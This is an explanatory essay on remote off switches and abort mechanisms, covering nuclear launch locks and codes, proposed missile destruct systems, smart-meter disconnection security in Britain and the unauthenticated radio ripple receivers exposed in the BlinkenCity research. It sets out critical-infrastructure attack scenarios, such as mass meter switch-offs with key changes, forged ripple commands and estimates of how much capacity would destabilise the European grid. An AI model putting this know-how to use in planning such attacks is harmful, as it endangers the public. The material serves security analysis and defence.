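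Fletcher's committee worried more about the opposite failure, a launch that nobody had ordered. The missile's designers had calculated extremely small probabilities of an accidental launch. The committee thought these figures had very little meaning, because the chance that the designers had overlooked the worst kind of failure was probably much higher. It also doubted that two officers were independent safeguards, because people in similar surroundings may act alike. It noted that aircraft hijackings and attacks on police officers came in spurts. Since fifty missiles could be launched at once, it suggested requiring more than two people. It said the question of the proper balance between safety and use "has not yet been answered".

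The committee did accept one stop function with little debate. Minuteman crews could fire their missiles in a ripple, one after another, and the enabling system could interrupt the ripple if word came that the first missile or two had been launched by mistake. Missiles already in flight would continue to their targets.

In August 1963 the defence department put off the decision on PALs for Minuteman because officials wanted to see a feasibility report first (U.S. Department of Defense, *Permissive link for Minuteman*, 1963).

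### The disputed code of eight zeros

Schlosser dates coded switches on American missiles and bombers to the early 1970s. The switches on Minuteman missiles may have protected very little at first. More than one source told him that the launch code was the same at every Minuteman site and consisted of eight zeros. The Air Force denies this and told Congress that such a code "has never been used to enable or launch" a Minuteman missile.

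Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, was the best-known proponent of the claim, and Blair (2015) defended it with the Air Force's own documents. The 1973 technical manual shows a panel with eight code wheels, which crews were to keep at zero under normal conditions. The launch checklist has no step for entering a different code, only one for turning a switch. SAC's official history for 1977 records that the command was removing the enabling code from the launch centres and fitting new panels that needed a code from higher authority.

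The manual alone is not conclusive, because a lock can be left at zero and still need other digits to open. The checklist and the official history are stronger evidence. If the enabling code was inside the launch centre until 1977, the crew had everything it needed to fire, whatever the digits were. The Air Force's denial does not address this.

Robert McNamara, defence secretary for most of the 1960s, apparently did not know that the locks on Minuteman missiles were ineffective. In a 2004 column, preserved in the blog post *CDI.ORG is now owned by a domain squatter* (2013), Blair recalls McNamara confidently saying he had personally seen to their installation. An authority can therefore be wrong for decades about whether its own failsafe works.

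SAC changed the system in 1977 to save money. It could manage with fewer crews if one officer were allowed to sleep during a shift, but that meant relaxing the rule that two people must always watch each other. A code sent from outside took the place of that constant watch. The missiles then depended on a message that an enemy might block, the kind of dependence the Air Force had resisted in the 1960s. SAC accepted it to reduce staffing, so its commanders had presumably come to think the danger was small or manageable.

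Crews had few ways to stop an accidental launch in the meantime. According to Blair, when instruments suggested that a missile was about to launch itself, security teams would park a truck on top of the silo, hoping it would fall in and crush the missile when the lid slid open. An enemy could not have triggered this desperate measure by radio.

### Codes that disable the weapon

The weapons laboratories developed PALs through several generations.

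| Category | Code | Main features |
|---|---|---|
| A | Four digits | Electromechanical switch for missile warheads |
| B | Four digits | Aircrew can work it from the cockpit; later versions limit the number of tries |
| C | Six digits | Limits the number of tries |
| D | Six digits | Accepts several codes, so that one message can unlock a chosen group of weapons; some codes are for training or for disabling the weapon |
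| F | Twelve digits | Apparently similar to D, with a longer code |

A four-digit code has only 10,000 combinations, and two people each held half of it. Schlosser thinks Category A locks were useful mainly for delay, because an expert with a stolen weapon could have opened it and defeated the lock within a few hours. A six-digit code has a million combinations, and the limited-try feature disables the weapon after too many wrong codes. If a lock allowed ten tries, a thief's chance of guessing a six-digit code would be 1 in 100,000. Without a limit, a patient thief would eventually succeed. Designers also wanted to keep thieves from bypassing the lock, so they built later weapons to become inoperative when somebody tampers with them, and only the weapons plant can then repair them.

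These protections stop a thief by disabling the weapon, so a saboteur who can reach the controls can disable it by entering wrong codes on purpose. The extra risk is small because the saboteur has to get past the guards, can disable only one weapon at a time, and could damage the weapon in other ways once there. If the weapons accepted codes by radio, the same feature would be far more dangerous, because an enemy could send wrong codes to a whole arsenal from a safe distance.

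PALs no longer play any role when a missile is launched. *Right of Launch* (Blair, Philippe and Weiner, 2020) explains that technicians unlock the PALs on silo and submarine missiles before fitting the warheads. A separate unlock code, which arrives with the president's order, controls the launch. This code can unlock particular missiles for particular targets, or it can be a universal code that unlocks them all. A president who orders a small strike and fears losing contact with the military has good reasons to release the universal code as well.

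Once the crews have that code, nobody can take it back remotely. New codes and equipment have to be delivered to each base, where the change often takes a full day, and some submarines may need days or weeks to return to port. During that time crews could fire without further permission, even if the president had decided to end the war. Blair and colleagues conclude that no command system can combine the flexibility needed in war with complete protection against unauthorised launch.

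Their argument is strong for the present system, but part of the problem is how slowly the codes can be changed. Engineers could design a command that relocks the missiles remotely, but an enemy who forged this stop command during a war could disarm the country. The military would then face a more serious form of Power's objection.

### Why submarines relied on their crews

The Navy resisted locks on its missiles for longer than the Air Force did because its submarines carry no foreign crews, are hard for thieves to reach at sea, and receive radio messages slowly and with difficulty. Mel Lyman, a retired captain, writes in *Crimson Tide*, a Naval Submarine League article that corrects the film of that name, that the Navy also considered a lock redundant because a submarine launch needs so many people. The captain and the executive officer had to announce the order over different systems,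 and the weapons crew would not proceed without hearing both.

In 1992 a government commission on preventing accidental and unauthorised launches recommended that submarines keep a critical component of the launch system in a safe that the crew could not open without a combination from outside. On 1 October 1997 the Navy began using such safes to hold the captain's launch key. The commission reasoned that the country could accept being slightly less ready now that the Cold War was over, and that a combination that opened the safe would give the captain a second proof that the order was real. Separate organisations create the two proofs and distribute them along independent routes that meet only at the top of the chain of command, so a forger would have to break into both. The commission did not recommend the safes to stop a rogue crew, an idea that, according to Lyman, it dismissed as a fallacy.

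The Navy wanted to make sure the safe would not deny it the missiles, so it required that the safe not delay a launch, lengthen the launch order or reduce reliability. The safe has two locks with the same combination, and opening either one is enough (a 1-of-2 rule), so one jammed lock doesn't prevent access. The team that sets the combination works in two groups that each know only half, so learning the whole combination takes both halves (a 2-of-2 rule).

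Schlosser reports that the crew can also get around the lock: if an attack has destroyed Washington and no code arrives, they can open the submarine's safes with a blowtorch. An enemy who blocks the code can therefore delay the launch but can't prevent it, and a few disloyal officers would have trouble cutting open a safe unnoticed. For a submarine that can stay hidden for weeks, a lock that only delays a launch is a sensible compromise between "always" and "never". Such a lock would suit a missile silo less well, because the silo might not survive the delay.

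### Frankel's proposal for destruction after launch

None of these locks helps once a missile has been launched. The 1971 Accidents Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union seems to assume that something can still be done. Article 2 requires each country to "make every effort" to render harmless or destroy any of its nuclear weapons involved in an accident or unauthorised incident before the weapon causes damage. Frankel thought it remarkable that the United States signed this agreement and then built nothing that could destroy a missile in flight. He searched the archives of the Air Force and several defence contractors and found no official study of whether to build such a system. A government without one could argue that the duty covers only the means it already has, but it would still have nothing to try once a missile was in the air.

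Frankel's 1990 scheme would first require a country to detect every launch of its own missiles immediately. Radars or sensors at the missile fields could report launches from silos, and the satellites that watch for enemy missiles could also detect launches from submarines. Cruise missiles give off too little heat for the satellites to detect, so each would carry a small transmitter to signal its launch, after a delay to keep the launch position secret.

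Someone then has to decide whether the launch was authorised. Frankel reserved this decision for the people who may order a launch, because only they can say what counts as unauthorised. If the president delegates the power to launch, the power to destroy a launched weapon has to be delegated to the same level. Below that level, different people should handle launching and destroying, so that a rogue launch crew could not also control the destruct command.

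The destruct signal would reach the missile through satellites, because the earth's curvature blocks a direct path for most of the flight. Frankel calculated that a distant satellite would need only about 12 watts to transmit it, even under cautious assumptions. The main costs would be the satellites and the changes to the part of the missile that carries the warhead.

The cheapest way to make the missile harmless would be to disarm the warhead in flight. But the target country would see the missile coming and might retaliate, so it would need proof that the missile was harmless. Radar could detect a non-nuclear explosion, but a dishonest government could stage one that left the warhead intact. Frankel therefore also considered a very small nuclear explosion far above the earth, which the target country's satellites could verify.

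Each missile would hold a secret random number of 32 binary digits, one of about 4.3 billion possibilities, and would destroy itself if it received that number. If the receiver accepted 100 tries, an enemy's chance of guessing correctly would be about 2 in 100 million. With 100 guesses at each of 400 missiles, the chance of destroying any of them would still be only about 1 in 100,000. The owner would change the codes regularly and send the new ones under a one-time pad, a random key that both ends hold and use only once. A one-time pad doesn't rely on a hard mathematical problem, so no advance in mathematics can break it, though a spy can copy the key.

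To guard against spies, Frankel proposed dividing the codes among separate centres, each holding the codes for only some of the missiles, so a thief would have to break into many centres to disarm the country. The owner could also split a single code between centres, or let any n of m pieces reconstruct it, so that losing one centre would not prevent a legitimate abort.

Frankel's final safeguard was the disable code, which would permanently switch off the destruct mechanism after an irrevocable decision to go to war. He suggested keeping the disable codes high in the chain of command even when launch codes were passed to lower levels, so that senior commanders could still destroy a missile fired through a misunderstanding.

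### Whether a technical objection remains

Frankel concluded that national security gave no "scientific, cryptographic, or logical basis" for rejecting such a system. He was right about guessing, but his argument about espionage is weaker because the disable code protects a missile only if the missile receives it.

Frankel expected destruct codes to be needed mainly when there was no all-out attack and communications still worked. The disable code, which switches off the destruct mechanisms, is meant for an all-out attack, when communications may fail. If the enemy strikes first and damages the control centres or satellites, the code may never reach the missiles, and they will fly with their destruct mechanisms switched on. The president could send the code before ordering an attack, but that helps only a country that has time to plan.

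Frankel's treatment of launch on warning, in which a country fires its missiles after detecting an attack but before the enemy's warheads land, has a larger gap. Frankel would not send the disable code in that case, because the system's main benefit would be to let the president cancel the launch if the warning proved false. For about twenty minutes, anyone who had stolen the destruct codes could then destroy the missiles. If the warning was correct, the enemy would be at war and would have a strong reason to use the codes. At any point in the flight, the missiles' owner can't both keep the ability to abort and eliminate the risk from stolen codes.

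McGeorge Bundy, once Kennedy's national security adviser, told Frankel that "the President would want to be told that there is no risk". No design can meet that standard, even one without a destruct mechanism, since someone might launch a missile by mistake. Frankel thought that during the Cold War an unauthorised launch might have been about as likely as an authorised one. If so, planners who considered only the danger of losing missiles in wartime ignored a case that was about as likely. But a mistaken launch might involve one missile, whereas stolen codes might disarm most of the force. Whether to accept the mechanism therefore depends on how well the owner can limit the number of missiles that one theft exposes.

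The retired submarine commanders whom Frankel consulted were "implacably opposed" to PALs and very uncomfortable with destruct mechanisms, mainly because both add complexity and so could make the missiles less reliable. If forced to choose, they somewhat preferred the destruct mechanism, which doesn't interfere with a commander's decision to fire. Random faults are probably a weaker objection than shared design errors. If faulty destruct devices blew up one missile in a hundred, a force of 400 would lose four. A design error in all the devices could lead to the loss of far more, and nobody can test for one under the conditions of a nuclear war. The destruct scheme would also add satellites, receivers and perhaps extra explosives, all of which somebody would have to maintain and guard.

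An abort button might also tempt a president to launch too early. Frankel presented the extra twenty minutes partly as an advantage, because they would make a threat to launch on warning more believable and so deter an attack. He acknowledged that a president might use the system to "play chicken" with nuclear weapons but thought this was unlikely, given history.

The record gives some reason to be less confident. The National Security Archive (2019) describes a SAC history of 1968 that presented "fire on warning" as the best military answer to a possible Soviet submarine attack on missile sites. General Lee Butler, who commanded the strategic forces at the end of the Cold War, said planners had built a system to drive the president "invariably toward a decision to launch under attack" (quoted in Blair, 2014). Advisers in such a system could easily present a launch as cautious because the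 president could still cancel it. The other side would see the missiles rise long before it saw them destroyed, and might fire its own in the meantime. Frankel proposed hotline messages to reassure the target country, but its leaders would have to believe an enemy's promise within a few minutes.

Allen and Levin revived the idea in 2024, with better technology. They proposed a one-way radio link, which they want the Pentagon to include in Sentinel, its programme to replace Minuteman. The military would set the link's codes just before launch, so a spy would have almost no time to steal them, but the abort centre would have to receive the new codes just as quickly, perhaps during an attack. Allen and Levin also assume that nobody has tampered with the missile's electronics. This assumption matters because the missiles are now deliberately cut off from outside communication in flight, and any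 receiver, however well protected, would end that isolation.

Frankel's conclusion therefore holds in a narrower form. A country could build a destruct system that an outsider would have practically no chance of triggering by guessing the code, but not one that is both usable throughout a launch on warning and immune to stolen codes. It would also have to trust that the ability to abort would not make its leaders more willing to launch.

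### Rockets that destroy themselves

On test ranges, the benefits of command destruct outweigh the risks, because a forged command would destroy one rocket, while a failure to stop a rocket could drop burning fuel on a town. The command usually sets off explosives on the airframe. After the space shuttle Challenger broke up in January 1986, a range safety officer used command destruct on the boosters, which were still flying. Frankel reports that another officer came within seconds of destroying a Trident II missile during its third test.

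American ranges have since moved towards autonomous flight termination, which does not need the radio command. An onboard computer compares the rocket's position and speed with limits that engineers load before launch, and destroys the rocket if it exceeds them. In February 2017, a SpaceX Falcon 9 became the first rocket launched from Florida's Eastern Range to rely on such a system.

A system that uses no radio command gives an adversary no destruct signal to forge or jam. It relies on sensors and software instead, so an adversary might try to feed the navigation equipment false signals or alter the limits before launch. The safety officer also can no longer use judgement, for instance to spare a rocket that has strayed slightly but threatens nobody.

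Autonomous termination could destroy a nuclear missile that veered off course, but it would not solve Frankel's problem. A missile launched by a rogue crew, or by a president responding to a false alarm, can stay on course to its target, and no onboard sensor can detect whether the order was legitimate. Engineers could instead build a missile that destroys itself unless it receives a coded message to continue, much as the bombers of 1958 turned back if they heard nothing. An enemy could then stop the attack by jamming the message, without stealing any codes.

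## The remote off switch in smart electricity meters

A smart electricity meter sends its readings to the energy company over a network, and many also contain a switch that lets the company cut off a household's supply remotely. In 2010, when companies had begun installing such meters by the million, Anderson and Fuloria, two security researchers at Cambridge University, asked what would happen if somebody else gained control of the switch. *Who controls the off switch?* (Anderson and Fuloria, 2010) called the result "a shocking vulnerability" and worked through the possible remedies, most of which had weaknesses.

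### Why energy companies wanted the switch

Unpaid bills were the main reason for the remote off switch. European suppliers generally can't simply cut off a household that owes them money, but they can move it to a prepayment meter, which supplies only the electricity the customer has already bought. With older meters, this took a court order and a home visit, and staff sometimes faced threats. A smart meter can be switched to prepayment remotely. The Italian utility ENEL, which had installed more than 30 million smart meters, made large savings this way. Anderson and Fuloria report in their survey *Smart meter security* that prepayment in South Africa cut the cost of collecting payments from about 10 per cent of turnover to about 5 per cent.

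Companies also hoped to sell interruptible tariffs, which offer cheaper electricity to customers who accept occasional cuts. The British government also had rationing in mind, because it feared power might run short after 2016 as old coal and nuclear stations closed. When engineers ration electricity by neighbourhood, they spare the lines that serve places like police stations, so every home on those lines keeps its power too. A switch in each meter would let them share the cuts more fairly. It would also let a government cut off families who missed an energy-saving target, though Anderson and Fuloria saw no immediate threat of that.

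Debt collection and rationing need very different switches. To collect debts, a supplier only has to disconnect a few households at a time and can wait for weeks. Rationing requires a command that can disconnect huge numbers of homes at short notice, which is also what an attacker would want.

### How an attacker could use it

In the scenario that Anderson and Fuloria feared most, a country puts tens of millions of meters under one head-end, the central system that sends them commands. An attacker takes over the head-end, switches off every meter, and then changes the meters' cryptographic keys so that they ignore legitimate commands to switch back on. Electricians and householders have to bypass the meters with jump leads. Millions of homes lose power for days or weeks. People die of cold or because their medical equipment fails, and others are electrocuted while handling live wires.

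Most of the damage would come from the change of keys, because it would prevent the company from restoring the supply remotely even after it regained control of the head-end. Contractors would have to visit every house, which might take a year or more. Anderson and Fuloria estimated in their survey that replacing 100 million European meters would cost perhaps 20 billion dollars and take five years. On a smaller scale, 55,000 prepayment meters in Soweto had to be replaced after customers found a flaw that gave them free credit.

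Cutting off so many customers at once could also harm the grid. In ITPro's *Government's smart meter project could be a security risk*, the technology consultant Nick Hunn warned that the sudden shock from an attack or a mistake would cause significant damage.

Attackers could already black out a city by other means. In 1996 the IRA planned to blow up transformers at three substations that supply London, which would have cut power to much of the city for months. The plot failed because a senior IRA commander was a British agent. A bombing needs people and explosives near the target, whereas someone attacking a head-end could be in another country. The switch therefore adds a danger even for a country whose power stations are already vulnerable. Anderson and Fuloria inferred this danger from the design, not from any incident.

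### The remedies and their weaknesses

The simplest remedy is a delay. If a meter has to give the household fourteen days' notice before it switches to prepayment, a mass attack that uses the prepayment command will be obvious long before anyone loses power. But rationing commands have to take effect sooner, so if a meter accepts them, an attacker could use them to cut the power without the delay. An attacker could also raise the price of electricity so high that prepayment customers run out of credit almost at once. Even if the company notices an attack in time, it still needs a way to stop it.

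Many prepayment meters have a reserve supply. When the credit runs out, the customer can press a button for about 20 more kilowatt-hours, which would last a typical British household two or three days. This gives the company some time, but a mass change of keys would take weeks. An unlimited emergency "on" button would solve the problem completely, but customers could then stop paying. This was a realistic worry because criminals had already stolen a machine that issues prepayment credit and sold electricity at a discount.

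Anderson and Fuloria's most promising suggestion was to avoid compulsory disconnection during shortages. A supplier could instead raise the price tenfold for two hours, from 15 pence per unit to 150, and customers with batteries would switch to them. Anyone whose battery was flat could still buy power from the grid. This would remove most of the opportunity to abuse the switch, although the attack on prepayment credit would remain. The authority would lose some control, because it can't be sure that enough people will respond to the price when the grid is close to failing.

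Another remedy would be for each meter to recognise the keys of all six large suppliers that Britain had at the time. If a supplier lost control of its key, its customers could register with another, which would take over their meters and restore the supply. Suppliers would then have a good reason to guard their keys, because a careless one would lose its customers. But a thief who stole any one of the six keys could use the same mechanism to take over every meter in the country, instead of only one supplier's. In terms of the voting model, this is a 1-of-6 rule. If each key has a 1 per cent chance of theft, the chance that a thief gets at least one is nearly 6 per cent.

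An attack is much harder if a takeover needs the agreement of two suppliers, or of a supplier and the regulator. The regulator's equipment could also limit approvals to a few thousand takeovers a day. This would contain an attack but slow the recovery. One supplier in Anderson and Fuloria's example has four million customers, so at 4,000 takeovers a day recovery would take almost three years. The regulator would need a way to lift the limit in an emergency, which an attacker would then try to exploit.

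Microsoft protects Windows updates with a second key that it keeps offline in a vault, in case someone steals the first. Meters could have a similar backup. A backup key works well against an outsider who steals a key once, but less well against an activist who has taken a job at the energy company and may still work there when the backup key replaces the stolen one.

A fixed set of keys would also shut new suppliers out of the market. The usual solution is a certificate, a signed statement from a higher body that a key belongs to a legitimate supplier. The regulator could issue the certificates, or any three existing suppliers could jointly admit a new one, though they would have no commercial reason to do so quickly. The meter manufacturers were another candidate, because they need a key in each meter anyway to authenticate software updates. Whichever body approves new suppliers becomes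 the most valuable target, because someone who stole its key could certify a fake supplier.

Anderson and Fuloria eventually suggested putting two keys in each meter, one for the manufacturer and a backup that might stay in a bank vault until the regulator persuaded a court to release it. They admitted that managing the backup would not be straightforward. A court hearing would protect the key against misuse, but people would have no electricity until the judge ruled.

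### The reverse of the nuclear problem

Some of these ideas came from the shared control of nuclear weapons. Anderson and Fuloria pointed out that meters pose the reverse problem, because the designer has to make sure the owner can turn meters back on after an attacker turns them off.

The two possible errors also differ in severity. Wrongly turning on a meter gives away some of the supplier's electricity, whereas wrongly turning off a million meters in winter could kill people. It would therefore make sense to require several signatures to cut off a supply but only one to restore it. But the recovery keys in the 2010 proposals restore power by taking control of the meter, so anyone who uses one can also switch the meter off. A key that could do nothing except turn the power on for a week would be much less dangerous to leave in several hands. Thieves could still use it to get free electricity,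 but only until the supplier noticed.

### What Britain built

Britain chose the centralised arrangement that worried the Cambridge researchers most. Every command passes through one organisation, the Data Communications Company (DCC), which connects suppliers to meters. Anderson, Fuloria and Leverett replied to the government's 2010 consultation with *Data Privacy and Security for Smart Meters*. They complimented officials on recognising the risk of unauthorised disconnection, but warned that a central system would be much more vulnerable than a distributed one. They also objected to the secrecy, because the consultation's chapter on security was four pages long and the government seemed to be asking the public to trust whatever it had arranged with GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency.

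According to ITPro, GCHQ's job included adding layers of security to stop all the meters from being disconnected at once. DCC's *Britain's secure smart meter network* describes a closed system, separate from the internet, that DCC designed with GCHQ's National Cyber Security Centre. Many of the operating rules are now public in the Smart Energy Code, which binds DCC and the companies that use its network. Smart Energy Code Company's *Your Security and Privacy Obligations* gives the aim as "no single point of vulnerability", and suppliers must pass a security assessment before connecting and another every year.

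The code separates critical commands from the rest, and an order to cut off a household is almost certainly critical. Smart Energy Code Company's *Service Request Processing Document* sets out how a critical command reaches a second-generation meter:

1. The supplier sends DCC a request.
2. DCC checks that the supplier may make requests of this kind, translates the request into the meter's format and returns it to the supplier.
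3. The supplier checks that the translation matches what it asked for, signs it with its own key and sends it back.
4. DCC checks the signed command and counts how many of the same type the supplier has sent recently.
5. If the number is within the limit, DCC adds its own authentication code and transmits the command.

Under this 2-of-2 rule, an attacker who controlled only DCC couldn't order a disconnection without the supplier's signature, but could hold back an order to restore a household's supply. An attacker with a supplier's key would still have to get past DCC.

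First-generation meters receive commands differently. Some suppliers began installing meters before the government had settled the security specifications, and Anderson and colleagues asked at the time whether officials would be willing to make them replace insecure ones. For these meters, DCC countersigns the supplier's request and passes it to a separate service provider, which checks both signatures and then has the instruction carried out. The supplier's signature seems to protect the request only as far as the service provider. If so, an attacker who controlled the provider's systems might be able to command the meters it serves without stealing any supplier's key.

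When a customer changes supplier, the meter has to accept the new company's key. An attacker who could fake such a change wouldn't need to steal the old supplier's key. The rules assign supplier changes to a separate role, the CoS Party (for "change of supplier"), which repeats most of DCC's checks, applies its own volume limit and signs the change. Its signing key is probably among the most dangerous in the system, because it works on every supplier's meters.

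### Limits on the number of commands

The volume limits are the main defence against a mass switch-off by someone who has stolen a genuine key. The government's draft of the code, *Annex C December 2015 SEC Consolidated* (2015), already required the suppliers and DCC to set them. Under Smart Energy Code Company's *Threshold Anomaly Detection Procedures*, the limit for each type of critical command is zero per day unless the supplier sets another number, so a supplier that never needs a command is protected against its misuse by default.

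DCC quarantines any command above the limit and alerts the supplier, which has 120 hours to examine it and send a signed instruction to release or delete it. Suppose a supplier with four million customers sets its limit at 2,000 disconnections a day (an invented figure). Someone who stole the supplier's key could then cut off 2,000 homes, or one customer in 2,000, before the limit took effect. This would be unpleasant for those households but would not threaten the country.

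The protection depends on suppliers setting low limits. If a proposed limit doesn't fit DCC's guidance, DCC telephones a senior officer at the company, using contact details it already has. This should catch a forged request for a higher limit, but not a dishonest officer, because DCC applies the limit if the officer confirms it. A signed release instruction has a similar weakness, since an attacker who has taken over enough of the supplier's systems might be able to approve the quarantined commands. DCC's own limits, which cover all suppliers together, offer some protection against this because DCC can insist on deletion when commands exceed them.

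Smart Energy Code Company's *Threshold Anomaly Detection* includes checks on whether a value inside a message is too high or too low. Such a check could catch the attack that drains prepayment customers' credit by setting an absurd price, if DCC has set a sensible limit for the price.

The published procedures contain few compulsory delays. DCC must process a supplier's new limits within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if the request is urgent, but it may act sooner. Unless there is an urgent security reason, DCC must give suppliers at least seven days' notice before it activates a new version of the software in communications hubs, which link the meters in a home to the network.

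Software is also the hardest route to close. Hunn worried that a rogue programmer at a meter company could insert code to turn off every meter on a chosen date a year later. Suppliers have to check that an update carries the right digital signature and is on a list of approved products, but neither check would catch the code if the manufacturer had signed the altered software without noticing. Independent testing might catch it, and NCSC's *CPA Security Characteristic Electricity Smart Metering Equipment* (2021) sets out the requirements a meter must meet to be certified. Limits on commands wouldn't stop this attack, because the code would turn the meters off without a command.

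### Recovery after an attack

Britain also adopted recovery keys. If an attacker steals a supplier's key, DCC can use a recovery key, or in some circumstances a separate contingency key, to put new credentials on the affected meters. Smart Energy Code Company's *SMKI Recovery Key Guidance* (2021) requires DCC to wait for a committee's decision before doing so. The committee tries to meet on the day it hears of the problem. It has to consider the safety and continuity of the energy supply, the cost of replacing meters by hand, and whether using the key would increase the risk of that key being compromised later. It pays particular attention to prepayment customers.

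This answers some of the questions that Anderson and Fuloria raised about who should control a backup key, and a committee on a conference call is much faster than a court. But the committee's approval is a procedural requirement, so whether someone could use the recovery key on a meter without it depends on how DCC stores the key. The guidance tells DCC to check that its "Key Custodians" are available, which suggests that no one person can use the key alone.

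Recovery also requires the supplier to list the compromised certificates and every meter that relies on them. According to the guidance, recovery will be impossible without this information. An attacker who wanted a long blackout would therefore have good reason to destroy the supplier's records as well as steal its key. The committee has pledged to rehearse its decisions at least once a year.

One set of rehearsals, run by the code's security committee, showed that the volume limits could hinder the response to an attack. Suppliers might need to send far more commands than usual, and DCC would quarantine those commands. Each supplier would have to submit new limits, because DCC was not allowed to change them itself. Smart Energy Code Company's *Implementing ADT changes in response to a Security Incident* (2024) describes a proposal to let DCC raise suppliers' limits temporarily, with the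 security committee's approval, and restore them once the backlog had cleared. DCC estimated that designing and building this would cost between £200,000 and £300,000.

The proposal is sensible, but it gives attackers another target. Someone with a stolen key who was constrained by the limits could stage a smaller incident first, hoping the committee would raise the limits. The committee could reduce this risk by raising them only for commands that restore supply.

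The British design is much stronger than the one Anderson and Fuloria feared in 2010. It requires two parties to approve a critical command, caps the number that get through, and provides a way to recover after a theft. The public documents can't show how well people follow the rules or how low the limits are. Ofgem's *Smart Meter Communication Licence* (2026) licenses DCC 2 Ltd to run the communications service from 14 April 2026, so the safeguards also have to keep working through a change of management.

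### Spain, Hungary and the Netherlands

In October 2014 the security researchers Javier Vazquez Vidal and Alberto Garcia Illera reported that they had taken apart a smart meter widely used in Spain and found poorly protected credentials inside. They concluded that an attacker could take control of such meters, falsify their readings and cut off the power. They did not test this by blacking out a neighbourhood, and the result is twelve years old, so it is weak evidence about the meters in use in Spain today. Such a flaw is most dangerous when every meter of a model holds the same key, because an attacker can then extract the key from one meter and use it on the others.

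Hungary had a more limited off switch when Anderson and Fuloria wrote. Each household had two meters, one for appliances that the customer controlled completely and one for water and space heating. The utility decided when to supply the customer's eight hours of cheap heat a day, which let it shift a good deal of demand. An attacker who took over the heating circuit could leave people with cold radiators and no hot water, which is serious in winter, but the lights, the refrigerator and any medical equipment would keep working. However, a heating switch is of little use to the supplier against customers who don't pay.

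In April 2009, the upper house of the Dutch parliament declined to approve a compulsory smart meter scheme because of privacy concerns. Detailed readings can reveal when people get up, eat and go to bed. The Netherlands is sometimes cited as a country that turned against smart meters, but this vote is not evidence that the Dutch thought the off switch too dangerous.

### Firms that can switch off large loads

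An attacker can now switch off a large amount of electricity demand without using the meters, because companies manage car chargers, heat pumps and home batteries over the internet, usually to move demand away from busy hours. Their commands don't have to pass through DCC, so DCC's limits and double signatures offer no protection if somebody breaks into one of these companies.

The British government addressed this in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was introduced in the House of Commons in November 2025 and had its second reading in January 2026. As introduced, the bill extended Britain's cyber security regulations to "large load controllers", firms that can control at least 300 megawatts through smart appliances. These firms would have to manage the risks to their systems and report serious incidents, giving a first notice within 24 hours and a full report within 72. The government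 reasoned that an attack on such a firm could disrupt the grid, which has to keep supply and demand in balance at every moment. An attacker could upset this balance by switching many appliances either on or off.

Three hundred megawatts is about what 43,000 home car chargers draw at 7 kilowatts each, so a firm could come under the rules by serving a fairly small share of the country's drivers. A threshold for each firm makes sense if attackers break into firms one at a time, and it spares small companies the expense of compliance. It works less well if several firms buy the same control software. Three companies with 250 megawatts each would all fall below the threshold, but a flaw in their shared software could give an attacker control of all 750 megawatts.

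## Security tests of stop functions in grids, trains and buses

Grid operators in central Europe can switch solar plants, wind farms, heaters and street lamps on and off by radio. This is called radio ripple control, after an older technique that sent switching signals along the power lines. EFR, a Munich company, runs three transmitters and counts about 1.35 million receivers that respond to them. Around 300 customers, mostly energy companies, use the transmitters to send commands to devices in Germany, Austria, Czechia, Slovakia and Hungary.

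A solar plant's receiver is a stop function. On a bright day, the panels can produce more power than the local lines can carry. The research service of the German parliament, the Bundestag, explains that a grid operator can reduce a plant's output only if it can control the plant remotely.

### Switching off a solar plant by radio

*BlinkenCity* (Bräunlein and Melette, 2024), a talk at a hacker conference in Hamburg, showed that the receivers act on commands from anyone whose signal reaches them, because neither of their two command languages authenticates switching commands. The two security researchers had noticed a receiver inside a broken street lamp in Berlin and wondered whether they could turn the city's lamps into a giant screen. They bought used receivers, built a weak transmitter for their laboratory and worked out how the commands were structured.

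They then sent forged commands to a working solar installation that was feeding about 2.5 kilowatts into the grid, and its output fell to zero within seconds. Their handheld transmitter had a range of about a metre, so the test showed that equipment in service has the weakness, but not that anyone could exploit it from far away. In a field trial in a Berlin park, they could use only the low power and the wavelengths that the law allows amateurs, so they never competed with EFR's real signal.

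### From one plant to the European grid

Positive Security's *BlinkenCity* (2025), the edited transcript of the talk, reports that neither EFR nor the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, knew how much power the receivers control. The researchers estimated the amount for Germany themselves from the national register of power plants, company documents and answers from press offices.

| What the receivers switch | Estimated capacity (gigawatts) |
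|---|---|
| Solar plants under 30 kilowatts | 4 |
| Solar plants of 30 to 100 kilowatts | 10 |
| Solar plants over 100 kilowatts | 6 (uncertain) |
| Wind | 20 (uncertain) |
| Night storage heaters | 10 |
| Heat pumps | 8 |
| Car chargers | 2 |

An attacker who switched off all the generation and switched on all the demand would unbalance the grid by 60 gigawatts, in a country whose demand peaks at about 70 gigawatts. That total is too high for any real moment, because the solar and wind figures are capacities that the plants rarely come near at the same time, and heaters that are already on can't add to demand. The two uncertain entries make up 26 of the 40 gigawatts of generation. For wind, Bräunlein and Melette looked up current figures for five companies that EFR had once named as examples, but could not confirm that all five still used the receivers. On the other hand, they left out other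 countries and other kinds of power plant.

An attacker would need much less than 60 gigawatts. The researchers calculated that a sudden shortfall of 18 gigawatts would lower the frequency of a fully loaded European grid from 50 hertz to 49, where equipment starts automatically disconnecting customers to save the rest of the grid. In May 2021, a sudden loss of 3.3 gigawatts in Poland lowered the frequency by 0.16 hertz. At that ratio, a drop of one hertz would take about 21 gigawatts, so the researchers' figure is plausible. Most of the homes that lost power would be disconnected by this equipment without receiving a forged command.

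A smaller shortfall could also do serious damage, depending on where in the grid it occurred. In 2006 engineers shut down a power line to let a cruise ship pass. This overloaded other lines, and the failures spread.

Range is the attacker's biggest obstacle. Reaching enough plants would take either a network of rogue transmitters or control of EFR's own. Positive Security thinks a hostile state would more likely break into EFR's computers or its transmitter sites. The researchers tested neither, but they came across data leaks and outdated software on EFR's websites. EFR fixed these problems.

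### The operator's reply

Bräunlein and Melette reported their findings to EFR in September 2024 and met the company in November. By their account, EFR already knew that the commands were unencrypted, because researchers at the University of Siegen had described some of the weaknesses in 2013. The company had developed an encrypted version in 2015, but "the market did not demand it". It also told them that it had not intended the receivers for large power plants and had not known that customers used them there. The researchers had found four receivers at one of Germany's largest solar parks, each controlling about 20 megawatts.

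In December, EFR's lawyers urged the researchers not to give the talk and asked them to remove the company's name. On the day of the talk, EFR publicly denied that anyone could overpower its transmitters with a network of smaller ones. The lawyers' letter had said that an attacker would need many very tall transmitters. The researchers took this as an admission that the attack was possible, but the lawyers may equally have meant that it was impractical. This account comes from one side of the dispute. Probably only a full-power trial, which the researchers offered to run, would settle the matter.

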